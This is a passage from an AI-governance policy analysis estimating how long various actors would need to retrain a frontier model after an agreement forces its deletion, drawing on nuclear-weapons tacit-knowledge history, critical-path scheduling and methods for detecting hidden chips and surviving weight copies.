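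A rule on stored outputs would be easiest to carry out if it applied only to the developer, which could delete its archives along with the weights. Extending the rule to customers would require companies to destroy business records and researchers to destroy data, and it would be hard to verify that they had. Even the narrower rule has a drawback, because investigators may need the old conversations to learn what the model did before its deletion. The parties could keep one sealed copy in another country, so that the developer could not regain access to it by expelling the inspectors.

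## What retained staff know and whether AI can replace them

The staff who trained a model still know how they did it after the model is deleted, although an agreement can influence where they work and how much practice they get. How much their memory helps a rebuilder depends on how much of the work relies on tacit knowledge, which is skill that people learn by practice and that documents don't fully record. If documents and software contain nearly everything needed, a developer could lose its original staff and rebuild with other good engineers. Otherwise, the few hundred people whom Scher and colleagues consider critical to frontier development may be more useful to a rebuilder than the experiment logs.

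### Uninventing the bomb

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) disputed the common claim that nuclear weapons cannot be uninvented. They argued that if designers stopped work and retired without training successors, much of their skill would be lost. A later government would still have the physics textbooks, but it would have to relearn the practical skills in much the same way as the first designers learned them.

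The first designers had badly underestimated those skills. In *Knowing Machines*, a 1996 book that includes a version of the argument, MacKenzie recounts that in 1942 Robert Oppenheimer thought that roughly six theorists could solve the theoretical problems of bomb design. Three years later, his laboratory at Los Alamos had a technical staff of about 3,000. Many of them worked on problems outside nuclear physics, such as casting explosives without cracks or bubbles.

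By the 1980s American nuclear weapon designers had computer programs of up to a million lines, but they considered a prediction good if the actual yield came within 25 percent of it. They told MacKenzie and Spinardi that a new designer needed five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. One had tried and failed to put everything he knew into a classified textbook. The United States had only about fifty good designers at the time.

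Countries that tried to copy the American bomb also had difficulty. The Soviet Union had a detailed diagram and description from the spy Klaus Fuchs, but took four years to build its version, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to build the original. Britain took five years, although more than twenty of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos and some of them helped to write a manual from memory. They could list the bomb's components but did not know how to make all of them. None knew, for example, how to make a crucible that could hold molten plutonium.

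These times are poor evidence of how long design takes, because both countries also had to produce the plutonium. MacKenzie accepts that design time cannot be estimated in months from the record. Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, is a better test because it had access to Los Alamos's documents and to American bomb material. It opened in September 1952, its first two bombs failed in 1953, and it had no successful test until March 1955. But Livermore chose to try a new kind of core instead of copying Los Alamos, so its failures may be due to the new design as much as to inexperience. Other countries' first tests all seem to have worked.

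An experiment at Livermore in the 1960s is evidence for the opposite view. The laboratory asked three young physicists who knew nothing about weapons to design a bomb from public information. According to Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb*, they submitted a design in 1967, after three years of part-time work, and reviewers judged it workable. But they did not have to build the bomb, and the countries that copied the American one had most of their trouble building it.

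Mackenzie and Spinardi, in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper version of their case, also accepted that people willing to take short cuts might build a crude device fairly quickly. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge is unlikely to stop a weapons programme but will probably cause more early failures, raise its cost and slow it down. This moderate conclusion fits most of this evidence.

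### Fogbank

The US government has paid to relearn how to make Fogbank, a secret material in the W76, a warhead carried by submarine-launched missiles. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains American warheads, began a programme to refurbish the W76 and needed more Fogbank. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by Congress's auditors, found that the government had kept few records when it made the material in the 1980s. Almost all the experts had since retired or left, and only a small pilot plant remained.

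The NNSA knew this and allowed two years for practice in a new plant, starting in March 2005. The plant opened about a year late, which left about half that time for practice. In March 2007 the agency found problems in the final batches. A crash programme failed to solve them by September, when the first warhead was due, and the warhead was finished a year late. Fogbank's problems cost $69 million: $22 million for fixing production, $23 million for developing a substitute, and $24 million for keeping the assembly plant ready and its technicians in practice.

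The cause seems to have been a missing impurity. According to Historic Mysteries, a popular history site, modern cleaning methods removed it from the ingredients, whereas the original process had left it in, and the first makers had not known it mattered. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile*, which summarises an account from Los Alamos, also points to the impurity. If this is right, even complete records might not have helped, because nobody would have thought to record the impurity.

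The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a critic of the weapons laboratories, argues that the auditors found bad management rather than a lack of expertise. Nuclear Watch New Mexico, another critic, says production resumed once the government gave it some priority. Bad management does explain much of the delay, since the NNSA lost half its practice time to a late building and had cut funding for trials in the pilot plant. But the agency had planned to spend two years relearning how to make a single material. Two years is a useful upper figure for relearning one step when the original staff have left and nobody has practised it for well over a decade. A developer that rebuilds soon after deletion, with its staff still in place, should need far less time.

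### What papers on frontier models leave out

Published AI papers mostly describe what worked. A developer's staff also know which ideas failed, and that is presumably much of what a company learns from its experiments.

Staff also know how to keep a large run going. In *PaLM* (2022), a paper on a Google model, Chowdhery, Narang and colleagues report that the model's prediction error jumped suddenly on about twenty occasions during training. Each time, they went back to a checkpoint about 100 steps before the jump and skipped the next few hundred batches of data. The same batches caused no trouble when training started from a different checkpoint, so the data alone did not cause the jumps. Nobody could fully explain why the remedy worked. In that respect it resembles much of what the bomb designers knew, but Google published it, so other developers did not have to rediscover it.

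Developers can also build this kind of skill into software. *OPT*, a 2022 paper by Zhang, Roller and colleagues, describes how Meta trained a model on about 1,000 chips over two months. Hardware failures alone forced engineers to restart the run by hand at least 35 times. Two years later, Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reported 466 interruptions in 54 days on about 16,000 chips, but only three needed significant manual work. Dennis describes the same change in biology, where a standard method for copying DNA once depended on one technician in each laboratory with "golden hands". Laboratories now buy a machine that does it.

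The mix of training data is harder to learn from outside. Meta's paper on Llama 3 reported a mix of about 50 percent general knowledge, 25 percent mathematics and reasoning, 17 percent code and 8 percent non-English text. Most leading developers publish nothing comparable, and even Meta's figures are of limited use to someone who does not know how Meta filtered each category.

Much of this knowledge is secret but not tacit. Physics Today's *Learning to Build the Bomb* quotes Spinardi and MacKenzie's definition of explicit knowledge as information that people can put into words or symbols and therefore store and copy. A developer's data proportions, settings and failed experiments are explicit in this sense, so a former holder that keeps its code and logs still has them. The staff add judgement, such as knowing which of ten thousand logged experiments still matter, or whether an odd result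 at small scale means a large run will fail.

### How long new laboratories have taken

New and reorganised laboratories give some idea of how long a team needs to reach the frontier without an earlier frontier model of its own to work from. The table shows the time from the start of each company or laboratory to a model at or near the frontier of its day, except for Meta, where the endpoint is the new laboratory's first major model.

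| Laboratory | Start | Model | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | March 2023 | Grok 3, February 2025 | 23 months |
| DeepSeek | July 2023 | R1, January 2025 | 18 months |
| Meta's reorganised laboratory | June 2025 | Muse Spark, April 2026 | 9 months |

xAI's founders came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and other leading laboratories, so it started with plenty of tacit knowledge. It had much less hardware, and part of its 23 months went on building Colossus, the data centre where it trained Grok 3. The company existed for four months before Elon Musk announced it, so counting from the announcement gives 19 months.

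DeepSeek had the opposite advantages. Its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, already had thousands of AI chips and engineers who knew how to run them, but DeepSeek hired mostly young researchers from Chinese universities. DeepSeek's report on V3, the model on which it built R1, says that the training run never had to return to an earlier checkpoint. Within 17 months, a team with little frontier experience had therefore learned to keep a large run stable. It could learn from published papers and open models, and perhaps from the outputs of American models.

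Meta was mostly rebuilding. After Llama 4 disappointed users, it put new leaders in charge but kept its data centres, its data and the code from its Llama models. It also made very large pay offers to researchers at rival companies, which suggests it did not think their published papers were enough. Physicists behaved similarly in the 1930s. Dennis describes how Merle Tuve, a leading experimenter, recruited a graduate of the Berkeley laboratory that had invented the cyclotron (an early particle accelerator) when he wanted to build one, even though Berkeley had published many papers on the design.

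None of these cases isolates the effect of staff. The times include hiring and raising money, and for xAI also construction, all of which a former holder could skip. The laboratories were trying to match the best models available, which kept improving, whereas the rebuilder specified earlier only has to match its old model. The cases also include only successes. A similar list of bomb programmes would omit Iraq, which had not finished after about fifteen years and whose greatest weakness, MacKenzie reports, was a shortage of skilled people. Meta's nine months is probably the closest guide to how long a well-equipped developer would take if it had lost many of its staff and could hire replacements from rivals. A developer that had kept its staff should be faster.

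### Whether AI agents can supply the skill

An AI agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out long tasks. If agents can do the work of frontier staff, a rebuilder needs fewer such staff. IFP, a Washington think tank, divides the work into engineering, which includes writing code for experiments and training runs, and research taste, which means deciding which experiments are worth trying.

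The evidence is stronger for engineering. Anthropic's models now do much better than people on a task of speeding up the training of an AI model in a fixed time. IFP also reports a more open-ended test, in which Anthropic's models proposed and tested ideas on an AI safety problem. In five to seven days they improved performance by 97 percent, compared with 23 percent for two human researchers.

In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February. The company measured this itself, using its own models as raters, and people still supervised the work. Even if the figure is accurate, Claude's effect on speed could be modest. If the work Claude leads took no time and everything else took as long as before, research and development would go only about 1.35 times as fast (1/(1 − 0.26)). This calculation leaves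 out Claude's help with work it doesn't lead. According to IFP, Epoch AI's tests showed no recent acceleration in AI progress as of August.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), working outside the companies, gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both resulting papers. Repeating one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol gave a similar result. Two papers are a small sample, but the questions were new and the judges knew the subject, so this tests research taste better than a task with a score to maximise.

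The two findings are compatible, because an agent can lead much of a company's routine research without being able to produce a paper that experts accept. The agents' success at engineering matters more to a rebuilder than their failure at original research, because a former holder only needs to repeat work recorded in its own logs, and much of that work is engineering. A state that has never trained a frontier model would have no such logs and would depend more on the agents' research taste.

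Deletion also limits which agents a developer can use to rebuild. In the case described earlier, the developer loses every model stronger than the best open-weight model, and open-weight models trail the frontier by roughly four to eight months. Anthropic's figure rose from below 1 percent to 26 percent in six months. If better models caused most of that rise, a developer relying on its own surviving models could have little more help than Anthropic had in February. It could get more help by buying access to a rival's best model, if the rival would sell it.

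Staff at a developer that has relied heavily on agents may also know less than they once did. When the United States suspended nuclear tests for three years from 1958, designers relied on and trusted their computer programs more. One designer told MacKenzie that young staff "really believe them if the old timers have left". If a model led a quarter of the research that produced its successor, nobody at the company may fully understand that quarter. If the company then deleted the model, it would keep the logs but lose the system that wrote many of them.

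This could change before the second case in the specification, in which the developer decides to rebuild two years after deletion. IFP notes that leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect to automate AI research fully by 2028, while a simple forecast by METR is that AI will do more than 99 percent of the tasks by 2032. If the companies' leaders are right, a developer rebuilding in late 2028 with access to a rival's best model might need very few of its former staff.

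### Terms on employment

An agreement could require a developer to disperse its frontier staff so that no single employer has a complete team. The British experience suggests this would slow a rebuild, since even twenty people from Los Alamos knew only parts of the work. Bomb designers also relied on senior colleagues to find mistakes in their proposals, and a scattered team would lose that review. But the staff would take their knowledge to new employers, some of them rivals or in other countries, so the dispersal that delays the former holder might help those employers build the capability sooner.

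Governments could instead pay the same people to work on permitted projects. IFP proposes something similar for a slowdown in automated research, with talent moving to safety work and new applications of existing models. One precedent is the International Science and Technology Center, which Russia, the United States, Japan and the European Union set up in Moscow in the 1990s to fund civilian research by former Soviet weapons scientists. Permitted work gives people a reason to stay where governments can see them, but it also keeps them in practice. MacKenzie notes that engineers at nuclear power stations learn skills that a bomb programme could use. Under the cap that Scher and colleagues propose, researchers could still train models of up to 10²⁴ FLOP with approval. They would stay familiar with data and model design and get out of practice mainly at running very large clusters.

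Employment reporting would interfere less. Each developer would list the people who had planned or run its largest training runs, and those people would tell an inspectorate when they changed employer or country. The list could cover only the most critical staff or every researcher at the top companies. Inspectors would look for groups of listed people joining the same obscure company or leaving work without explanation. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposed agreements and found that five protect whistleblowers and four use interviews or other human sources, so monitoring employment would add to methods that several proposals already include.

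Nobody has measured how quickly frontier training skills fade. The Fogbank case and MacKenzie's argument both concern gaps much longer than two years, long enough for most experts to leave. A developer could also prepare for a gap. In 1995 American weapons laboratories were recording what their designers knew on disks, tapes and paper, and a Los Alamos manager told the Los Angeles Times (1995) that without this they would be "hard-pressed to reconstitute nuclear weapons production". An AI developer already holds most of its discussions in writing, and AI agents could search those records.

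Even a modest loss of skill could matter to a rebuilder with many chips, because preparation takes up most of its time. In the earlier example of a rebuild two years after deletion, with 100,000 chips and methods improving threefold a year, preparation took 60 days and training took 16. If losing experienced staff doubled the preparation time, the total would rise from 76 days to 136. With 10,000 chips, it would rise from 221 days to 281, a much smaller proportional increase.

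The strongest objection to all these terms is that they restrict people who have done nothing wrong. Researchers would lose some privacy under a reporting rule and much more under forced dispersal, which could also end careers. California, where many leading American developers are based, does not even let most employers stop departing staff from joining a competitor. These researchers are also often the people best able to make AI systems safer, and treating them as suspects could drive some of them to countries outside the agreement. Offering them voluntary, paid work that the agreement permits avoids most of these problems, but someone determined to rebuild the capability can offer more money.

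Enforcement would be difficult even with public support. An engineer can advise a secret project by video call without changing jobs, and inspectors would have trouble telling the call from an ordinary conversation. Koopmanschap and Barten note that smaller facilities employ fewer people and so leave fewer traces. As agents take over more of the engineering, a secret project will need fewer listed people, so inspectors who track those people's movements will be less likely to notice it.

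## Combining the inputs into one estimate

Chips, methods, surviving models and staff affect different parts of a rebuild, so an analyst needs a plan of the whole project to see how much each one matters. Engineers plan large projects with the critical path method. They list the tasks, estimate how long each will take, note which must finish before others can start, and find the longest chain of dependent tasks. The length of that chain is the shortest time in which the project can finish, so a delay to any task on it delays the whole project. Other tasks can run somewhat late without changing the finish date.

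*Anatomy of a Project to Produce a First Nuclear Weapon* (Harney, Brown and colleagues, 2006) applies this method to a state that secretly builds a first small batch of bombs. The plan has about 200 tasks and takes 338 weeks. Doubling every resource, including the budget, cuts this only to 260 weeks, partly because each task has a minimum duration that extra money and labour cannot shorten. If the state steals enriched uranium, and so skips the hardest stage, it still needs 208 weeks, although some people regard such a theft as nearly equivalent to having a weapon. One purchase in the plan has 24 weeks of slack, so export controls that held it up for five months would not delay the bombs.

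### The stages of a rebuild

Four stages are enough for a first estimate of how long an AI rebuild would take. The rebuilder gathers chips and people, runs experiments and prepares data, pretrains the model, and then post-trains and tests it.

Some of this work can overlap. Engineers can filter data and run small trials while colleagues are still finding chips for the main run. They can also write the practice tasks for post-training while pretraining is under way. But post-training needs a pretrained model, and the final test needs a finished one. The longest chain is therefore

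reconstitution time = the longer of (gathering, experiments and data) + pretraining + post-training and tests

This is a simplification, because experiments need some chips and a rebuilder can start pretraining before the last chips arrive. An analyst with better information could split the stages further, as Harney and colleagues did.

### Why the savings cannot simply be combined

Suppose an analyst believes that a year of better methods cuts the compute needed to a third, that distillation cuts it to a third of that, and that the rebuilder has ten times as many chips as expected. Together, these would make training 90 times as fast, but they wouldn't shorten preparation or testing. If preparation and testing take two months, the rebuild still takes at least two months.

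Some of the savings also overlap, such as those from catch-up progress and distillation. Similarly, a developer that has already replaced much of its reinforcement learning with stored outputs gains less from a rival's outputs.

Adding up the days saved by separate changes does not work either when tasks run side by side. Suppose gathering takes 180 days and experiments, run at the same time, take 120. Cutting gathering to 60 days saves only 60 days overall, because the experiments still take 120. Cutting the experiments to 60 days saves nothing, because gathering still takes 180. Doing both saves 120 days, twice the sum of the separate savings.

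Epoch AI thought that companies with a tenth of the leaders' compute probably could not make up the difference through their own research, copying and distillation. Part of its argument is that the leaders also keep improving, which does not matter to a rebuilder with a fixed target. But Epoch AI also notes that even a company that instantly understood a rival's methods would still need perhaps three months for a new training run.

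### Three rebuilders

The following example compares a former leader rebuilding openly using 1 million H100-equivalents, a secret programme using 100,000, and a laggard using 10,000. Every duration is an illustrative assumption.

The deleted model took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, a fifth of it in inefficient reinforcement learning. As calculated earlier, pretraining and reinforcement learning would each take 116 days on 100,000 chips. Neither can take less than a week, however many chips the rebuilder has. The final tests take 15 days.

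The former leader has kept its staff, code and logs. It needs 15 days to take chips away from other work and 45 days for experiments and data.

The secret programme is run by the former leader's government and has some of the old staff and records. It needs 180 days to assemble chips and people without attracting attention, and 120 days for experiments and data. A hidden stock of 100,000 chips is plausible. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them, and that hundreds of thousands to millions have no known owner. The discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, a post by the Plan A team, cites a much larger median of 1.5 million chips for a Chinese project in Plan A's scenario, before allowing for detection.

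The laggard, which never had the model, needs 90 days to gather people and prepare its chips, and 210 days for experiments and data. The 210-day figure is loosely based on AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins. According to Epoch AI, a small team of academics came close to reproducing it within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. The comparison is weak because AlphaFold 2 was much smaller and narrower than the model in this example.

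If the decision to rebuild comes two years after relinquishment, the compute needed has fallen ninefold, or threefold a year. Each rebuilder settles on its methods when it starts its experiments. The number of chips and the times for gathering and preparation stay the same, on the assumption that better AI agents make up for any loss of skill.

The example also assumes that nobody publishes an equally good model. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, matched the cyber capabilities that the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. If open-weight models continue to lag by about that much, the estimates for two years later all fall to days.

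All figures in the table are in days.

| Rebuilder and date of decision | Waiting | Chips and people | Experiments and data | Pretraining | Post-training and tests | Longest chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Former leader, at relinquishment | 0 | 15 | 45 | 12 | 27 | 84 |
| Former leader, two years later | 0 | 15 | 45 | 7 | 22 | 74 |
| Secret programme, at relinquishment | 0 | 180 | 120 | 116 | 131 | 427 |
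| Secret programme, two years later | 0 | 180 | 120 | 13 | 28 | 221 |
| Laggard, at relinquishment | 646 | 90 | 210 | 166 | 181 | 1,203 |
| Laggard, two years later | 0 | 90 | 210 | 129 | 144 | 483 |

Training with the methods available at relinquishment would take the laggard's 10,000 chips more than six years. It finishes sooner if it waits until better methods cut the training to about 11 months, the limit explained earlier for a rebuilder that cannot buy chips. At a threefold improvement a year, that takes 646 days, during which the laggard can gather its staff. A laggard that decides to rebuild on the first day therefore finishes only ten days before one that decides two years later.

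Even if the former leader decides to rebuild at relinquishment, pretraining takes only 12 of its 84 days. Experiments and data take 45, so its time depends mostly on its staff and records. Chips would matter more if an agreement removed most of them. With 100,000 chips instead of a million, the former leader would need 292 days instead of 84. If it decided two years later, the same loss would raise its time only from 74 days to 86, unless the agreement also slowed algorithmic progress.

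The secret programme changes in a similar way. At relinquishment it would need 427 days, more than half of them for training. Two years later it would need 221 days, 180 of them for gathering chips and people, so measures that make chips and staff harder to assemble unnoticed would delay it most.

Chips still largely determine the laggard's time. Two years after relinquishment, its training takes 258 days and its experiments and data take 210. A laggard that decides at relinquishment to rebuild the capability would do better to spend the wait buying chips. With 100,000 chips, it would finish sooner than by waiting, provided it could get them within about two and a half years. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* notes that buying tens of thousands of chips takes long negotiations and that delivery is slow. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive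 AI Data Centers* (2026) reports that gigawatt sites take from just over a year to about 3.6 years to build, and 100,000 chips need only about a sixth of a gigawatt. A laggard free to buy chips could therefore probably beat the 1,203 days in the table, so that figure is a reasonable guide only if the agreement also controls the chip supply.

### Ranges and percentiles

A total of 427 days looks more precise than it is. Analysts can show the uncertainty by giving each stage a range and calculating many possible totals. Denain and Wu did this for training costs, drawing 50,000 random combinations of their inputs. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast*, which predicts how fast AI research might speed up, also divides its forecast into stages, gives each a distribution and runs a simulation.

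With only a few values for each stage, an analyst can do the calculation by hand. Suppose gathering, experiments and data, and training are each equally likely to take half, the same, or twice the time shown in the table, while tests still take 15 days. This gives 27 equally likely combinations. The 10th percentile is roughly the third-shortest total, and the median is the fourteenth-shortest.

Pretraining and reinforcement learning share a single draw because the same things, such as how well the chips perform, make both fast or slow. Denain and Wu similarly used one draw of chip utilisation for all models in each simulated case.

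| Rebuilder and date of decision | 10th percentile (days) | Median (days) |
|---|---|---|
| Former leader, at relinquishment | 59 | 86 |
| Former leader, two years later | 52 | 74 |
| Secret programme, at relinquishment | 311 | 491 |
| Secret programme, two years later | 149 | 269 |
| Laggard, at relinquishment | 868 | 1,203 |
| Laggard, two years later | 324 | 564 |

Adding up the most likely duration of each stage tends to give too short a median, because doubling a stage adds more time than halving it saves, and because two tasks run side by side take as long as the slower one. The secret programme's median at relinquishment, for example, is 491 days, although its middle values add up to 427.

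Adding up the shortest durations gives 221 days for the secret programme, which is too low for a 10th percentile if the stages are independent, because only one of the 27 combinations is that short. But the stages may not be independent, since a government that gives the project top priority could speed up all of them at once. If all three stages were always fast, average or slow together, the secret programme would have a one-in-three chance of finishing in 221 days, and its 10th percentile would fall from 311 to 221.

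### Why a verifier uses the low end

A government that plans around the median accepts an even chance that the rebuilder will finish sooner. Suppose that detecting and answering the secret programme would take 400 days. That is less than the median rebuilding time of 491 days, but the programme finishes sooner than 400 days in eight of the 27 combinations, or about 30 percent of the time. A government that planned around the 10th percentile, 311 days, would see that its response was too slow.

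Overestimating the reconstitution time is also worse than underestimating it. Governments may pay for more inspections than they need if the estimate is too short, but they may not find out about a rebuild until the new model exists if it is too long. Still, a very short estimate could lead governments to demand inspections so intrusive that nobody signs, or to treat minor paperwork delays as emergencies. The 10th percentile is a compromise, and the parties could reasonably choose the 5th or the 20th.

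A government that relies on its own ability to rebuild should use the high end of the estimate for itself. Suppose two former leaders both match the one in the example, and one starts to rebuild in secret without being slowed by the secrecy. The other notices after 90 days and starts rebuilding then. If both take the median time of 86 days, the cheater leads by 90 days. If the cheater takes 59 days (the 10th percentile) and the other takes 153 (the 90th), the lead is 184 days.

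### The chance of a hidden copy

All these figures assume that nobody kept the weights. A surviving copy would cut the time to hours or days, so an estimate should combine two possibilities, a copy with probability *h* and retraining with probability 1 − *h*.

The copy accounts for the fastest *h* of all outcomes. To find the overall 10th percentile, the analyst reads the retraining results at the lower percentile

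(0.10 − *h*) / (1 − *h*)

If the chance of a copy, *h*, is 5 percent, the overall 10th percentile is the 5.3rd percentile of the 27 totals, which is the second-shortest. Once *h* reaches 10 percent, the copy accounts for the entire bottom tenth of the estimate, so the 10th percentile is practically zero. The next table applies this to decisions made at relinquishment.

| Chance of a hidden copy | Former leader, 10th percentile | Former leader, median | Secret programme, 10th percentile | Secret programme, median |
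|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 59 days | 86 days | 311 days | 491 days |
| 5% | 52 days | 86 days | 251 days | 491 days |
| 15% | About zero | 84 days | About zero | 487 days |

The medians barely change, so an official who saw only those could miss the problem. At 15 percent, the low end of the estimate is zero whether retraining would take three months or ten years, and giving up more chips would not raise it.

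If inspectors obtained better evidence of deletion, and the chance of a hidden copy fell from 12 percent to 8, the 10th percentile of the secret programme's reconstitution time would rise from zero to 221 days. When a hidden copy is a serious possibility, parties with a limited verification budget should probably spend it on confirming that the weights were deleted before they spend it on making retraining slower.

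The same calculation applies to a laggard that may have stolen the weights before deletion. In either case the probability is a judgement, and inspectors may disagree about whether it is 5 or 15 percent. Whether the estimate drops to zero also depends on the chosen percentile, since a 5 percent chance of a copy is enough to bring the 5th percentile to zero. An estimate should therefore report the chance that a copy exists separately from the time retraining would take without one.

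### Checking the estimate

An analyst can find out which assumptions matter by changing them one at a time. The table shows how four such changes affect the length of the longest chain, in days, for a decision made at relinquishment.

| Change | Former leader | Secret programme | Laggard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84 | 427 | 1,203 |
| Ten times as many chips | 74 | 218 | 457 |
| A third of the training compute | 74 | 272 | 838 |
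| Experiments and data take twice as long | 129 | 487 | 1,413 |
| Gathering takes twice as long | 84 | 607 | 1,203 |

Better information about how much research the former leader has to repeat could change the estimate of its reconstitution time by half, while better intelligence about its chips would hardly improve the estimate. For the secret programme, how quickly it can gather chips and people is one of the most important inputs and also the hardest to observe.

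The size of the deleted model greatly affects how long the slower rebuilders need. If the model took 10²⁶ FLOP to train instead of 5 × 10²⁶, the secret programme's time would fall from 427 days to 241 and the laggard's from 1,203 to 668. The assumed rate of algorithmic progress mainly affects the laggard. If the compute needed falls sixfold a year instead of threefold, a laggard that decides to rebuild two years after relinquishment needs 289 days instead of 483. The same change saves the secret programme only 12 days and the former leader none.

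Gan makes similar checks in his model of a pause. If the follower absorbs the leader's knowledge half as fast, it catches up in 14.9 months instead of 12, whereas if its research capacity grows half as fast, it catches up in 13.3. He describes his model's dates as conditional on its inputs, not as forecasts, and an estimate of reconstitution time needs the same qualification.

An estimate of reconstitution time should come with its inputs, its percentile and the assumed chance of a hidden copy. If an official says that a rebuild would take "about a year" without giving the stages, nobody can check or update the figure. The same is true of the six months that people have quoted for a Japanese nuclear bomb since at least 1986.

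An estimate also needs to name the rebuilder. In this example, the time needed to rebuild the same model ranges from 74 days to more than three years, depending on who rebuilds it and when they decide to do so. A government that quotes only the laggard's time may be right about the laggard but ignores the former leader.

Old efficiency rates can make an estimate look more careful than it is. Applying the 1.7-fold annual rate measured for AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition model, to the laggard two years after relinquishment would produce an estimate of 1,019 days instead of 483. The arithmetic would be correct, but the estimate would overstate the time governments had by about a year and a half.

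## Whether there is time to detect and answer a rebuild

An estimate that a rebuild would take ten months is of little use to a government that does not know how long it would need to notice the rebuild and stop it. Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem. The IAEA estimates how long a state would need to turn each kind of nuclear material into the metal parts of a bomb, and uses these estimates to set goals for how soon its inspectors should detect missing material.

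| Material | Time to make bomb parts | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7 to 10 days | 1 month |
| The same materials as pure compounds, such as oxides | 1 to 3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same materials in spent reactor fuel | 1 to 3 months | 3 months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium | 3 to 12 months | 1 year |

Inspectors check most often where conversion is quickest. But every goal is at least as long as the slowest conversion time in its row, so inspectors could meet the goal and still arrive after the state had made the parts, three weeks after in the case of plutonium metal.

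A government also needs time to decide and act after it detects a rebuild. Gan cites a 1989 US assessment of how to verify the START nuclear treaty. The assessment separated collecting information, judging whether cheating matters strategically, and having countermeasures ready in time, which correspond to detecting, deciding and acting.

The table applies the same approach to the three illustrative rebuilders from the previous section. Suppose governments need 60 days to agree on a response and 30 to carry it out. The table subtracts those 90 days from the 10th percentile of each rebuilding time, assuming nobody has a hidden copy of the weights.

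| Rebuilder and date of decision | 10th percentile (days) | Left for detection (days) |
|---|---|---|
| Former leader, at relinquishment | 59 | None |
| Former leader, two years later | 52 | None |
| Secret programme, at relinquishment | 311 | 221 |
| Secret programme, two years later | 149 | 59 |
| Laggard, at relinquishment | 868 | 778 |
| Laggard, two years later | 324 | 234 |

The former leader could announce its rebuild on the first day and still finish before anyone stopped it. At first, a check every six months would be enough to catch the secret programme in time, but two years later inspectors would have to check at least every two months.

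Inspectors would also have to look for different things if the secret programme started later. If it starts at relinquishment, training and tests take up the last 247 of its 427 days, so inspectors who notice the main training run as it begins have time to act. If it starts two years later, better methods cut training and tests to 41 days. Governments that need 90 days to respond would then have to notice the programme while it was still gathering chips and people.

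### Finding hidden chips

Satellites detect large data centres mainly by their cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten say this sign disappears as a site gets smaller, and they put the lower limit of reliable detection at about 10 megawatts.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling | Appearance from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Very unusual for a building of about 2,000 square metres |
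| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Similar to a hospital, hotel or supermarket |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Small outdoor units | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |

The 10-megawatt limit comes from one study, in which a program that classified satellite images found every data centre above that size and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller ones.

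Other methods have similar limits. Aircraft can take sharper pictures, but a state can close its airspace. Electricity records show which customers use a lot of power day and night, but those using 10 megawatts include smelters, cryptocurrency mines and large university campuses as well as data centres. A site using 0.1 megawatts is one of millions of ordinary commercial customers. Inspectors would also need the electricity company's help, which a cheating government could prevent.

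All this assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. If a state is trying to, Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could not rule out a hidden facility of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although the larger size would be hard to hide.

Sales records can reveal chips that satellites miss. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) finds evidence in indictments and news investigations that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled into China by the end of 2025. Its median estimate of the true total is 660,000, about a third of China's computing power, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. These figures show that large numbers of chips can cross a border despite export controls, but they don't measure hidden capacity, because many of the chips may be in data centres that foreign governments know about.

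Tracing individual shipments is slow. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went to Hong Kong and mainland China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million, enough to buy a little over 400 H100s at 2025 prices.

Plan A gives a median estimate that a competent Chinese project, starting a year before the agreement, could divert about 0.5 percent of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The 80 percent range is 0.1 to 1.4 percent. In an online summary of the plan, Rodriguez and Cox say that about 99 percent of AI computing power sits in large data centres that governments could declare. Astral Codex Ten, also describing the plan, puts the traceable share at 98.5 percent. The remainders, about 1 and 1.5 percent, are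 close to Plan A's range.

The secret programme in the example has about 100,000 chips, or half a percent of the 20.2 million frontier chips that Epoch AI counted. It could repeat a training run the size of Grok 4's in 145 days. The run would take about two years at one end of the range and about 50 days at the other.

Plan A's team is less worried about a project of this size than these numbers might suggest. According to Astral Codex Ten, even a project with 1.5 percent of the world's chips would need more than a decade to produce an AI that gave its owner a decisive advantage. But that project would be trying to build something new, while a rebuilder only has to repeat one old training run. Hidden chips that could be a tolerable risk under Plan A could therefore be a serious risk under an agreement to give up existing models.

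If governments track every new chip from the factory, the search for hidden chips matters most when the agreement begins. Tracking is feasible because few companies make the essential parts. ASML, for example, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. But inspectors also need equipment to check what known data centres are doing, and *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report, concludes that this appears possible "within a few years" given serious effort. A secret programme that began when the agreement was signed might finish in 14 months, before the full verification system was working.

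### Gan's model of a pause

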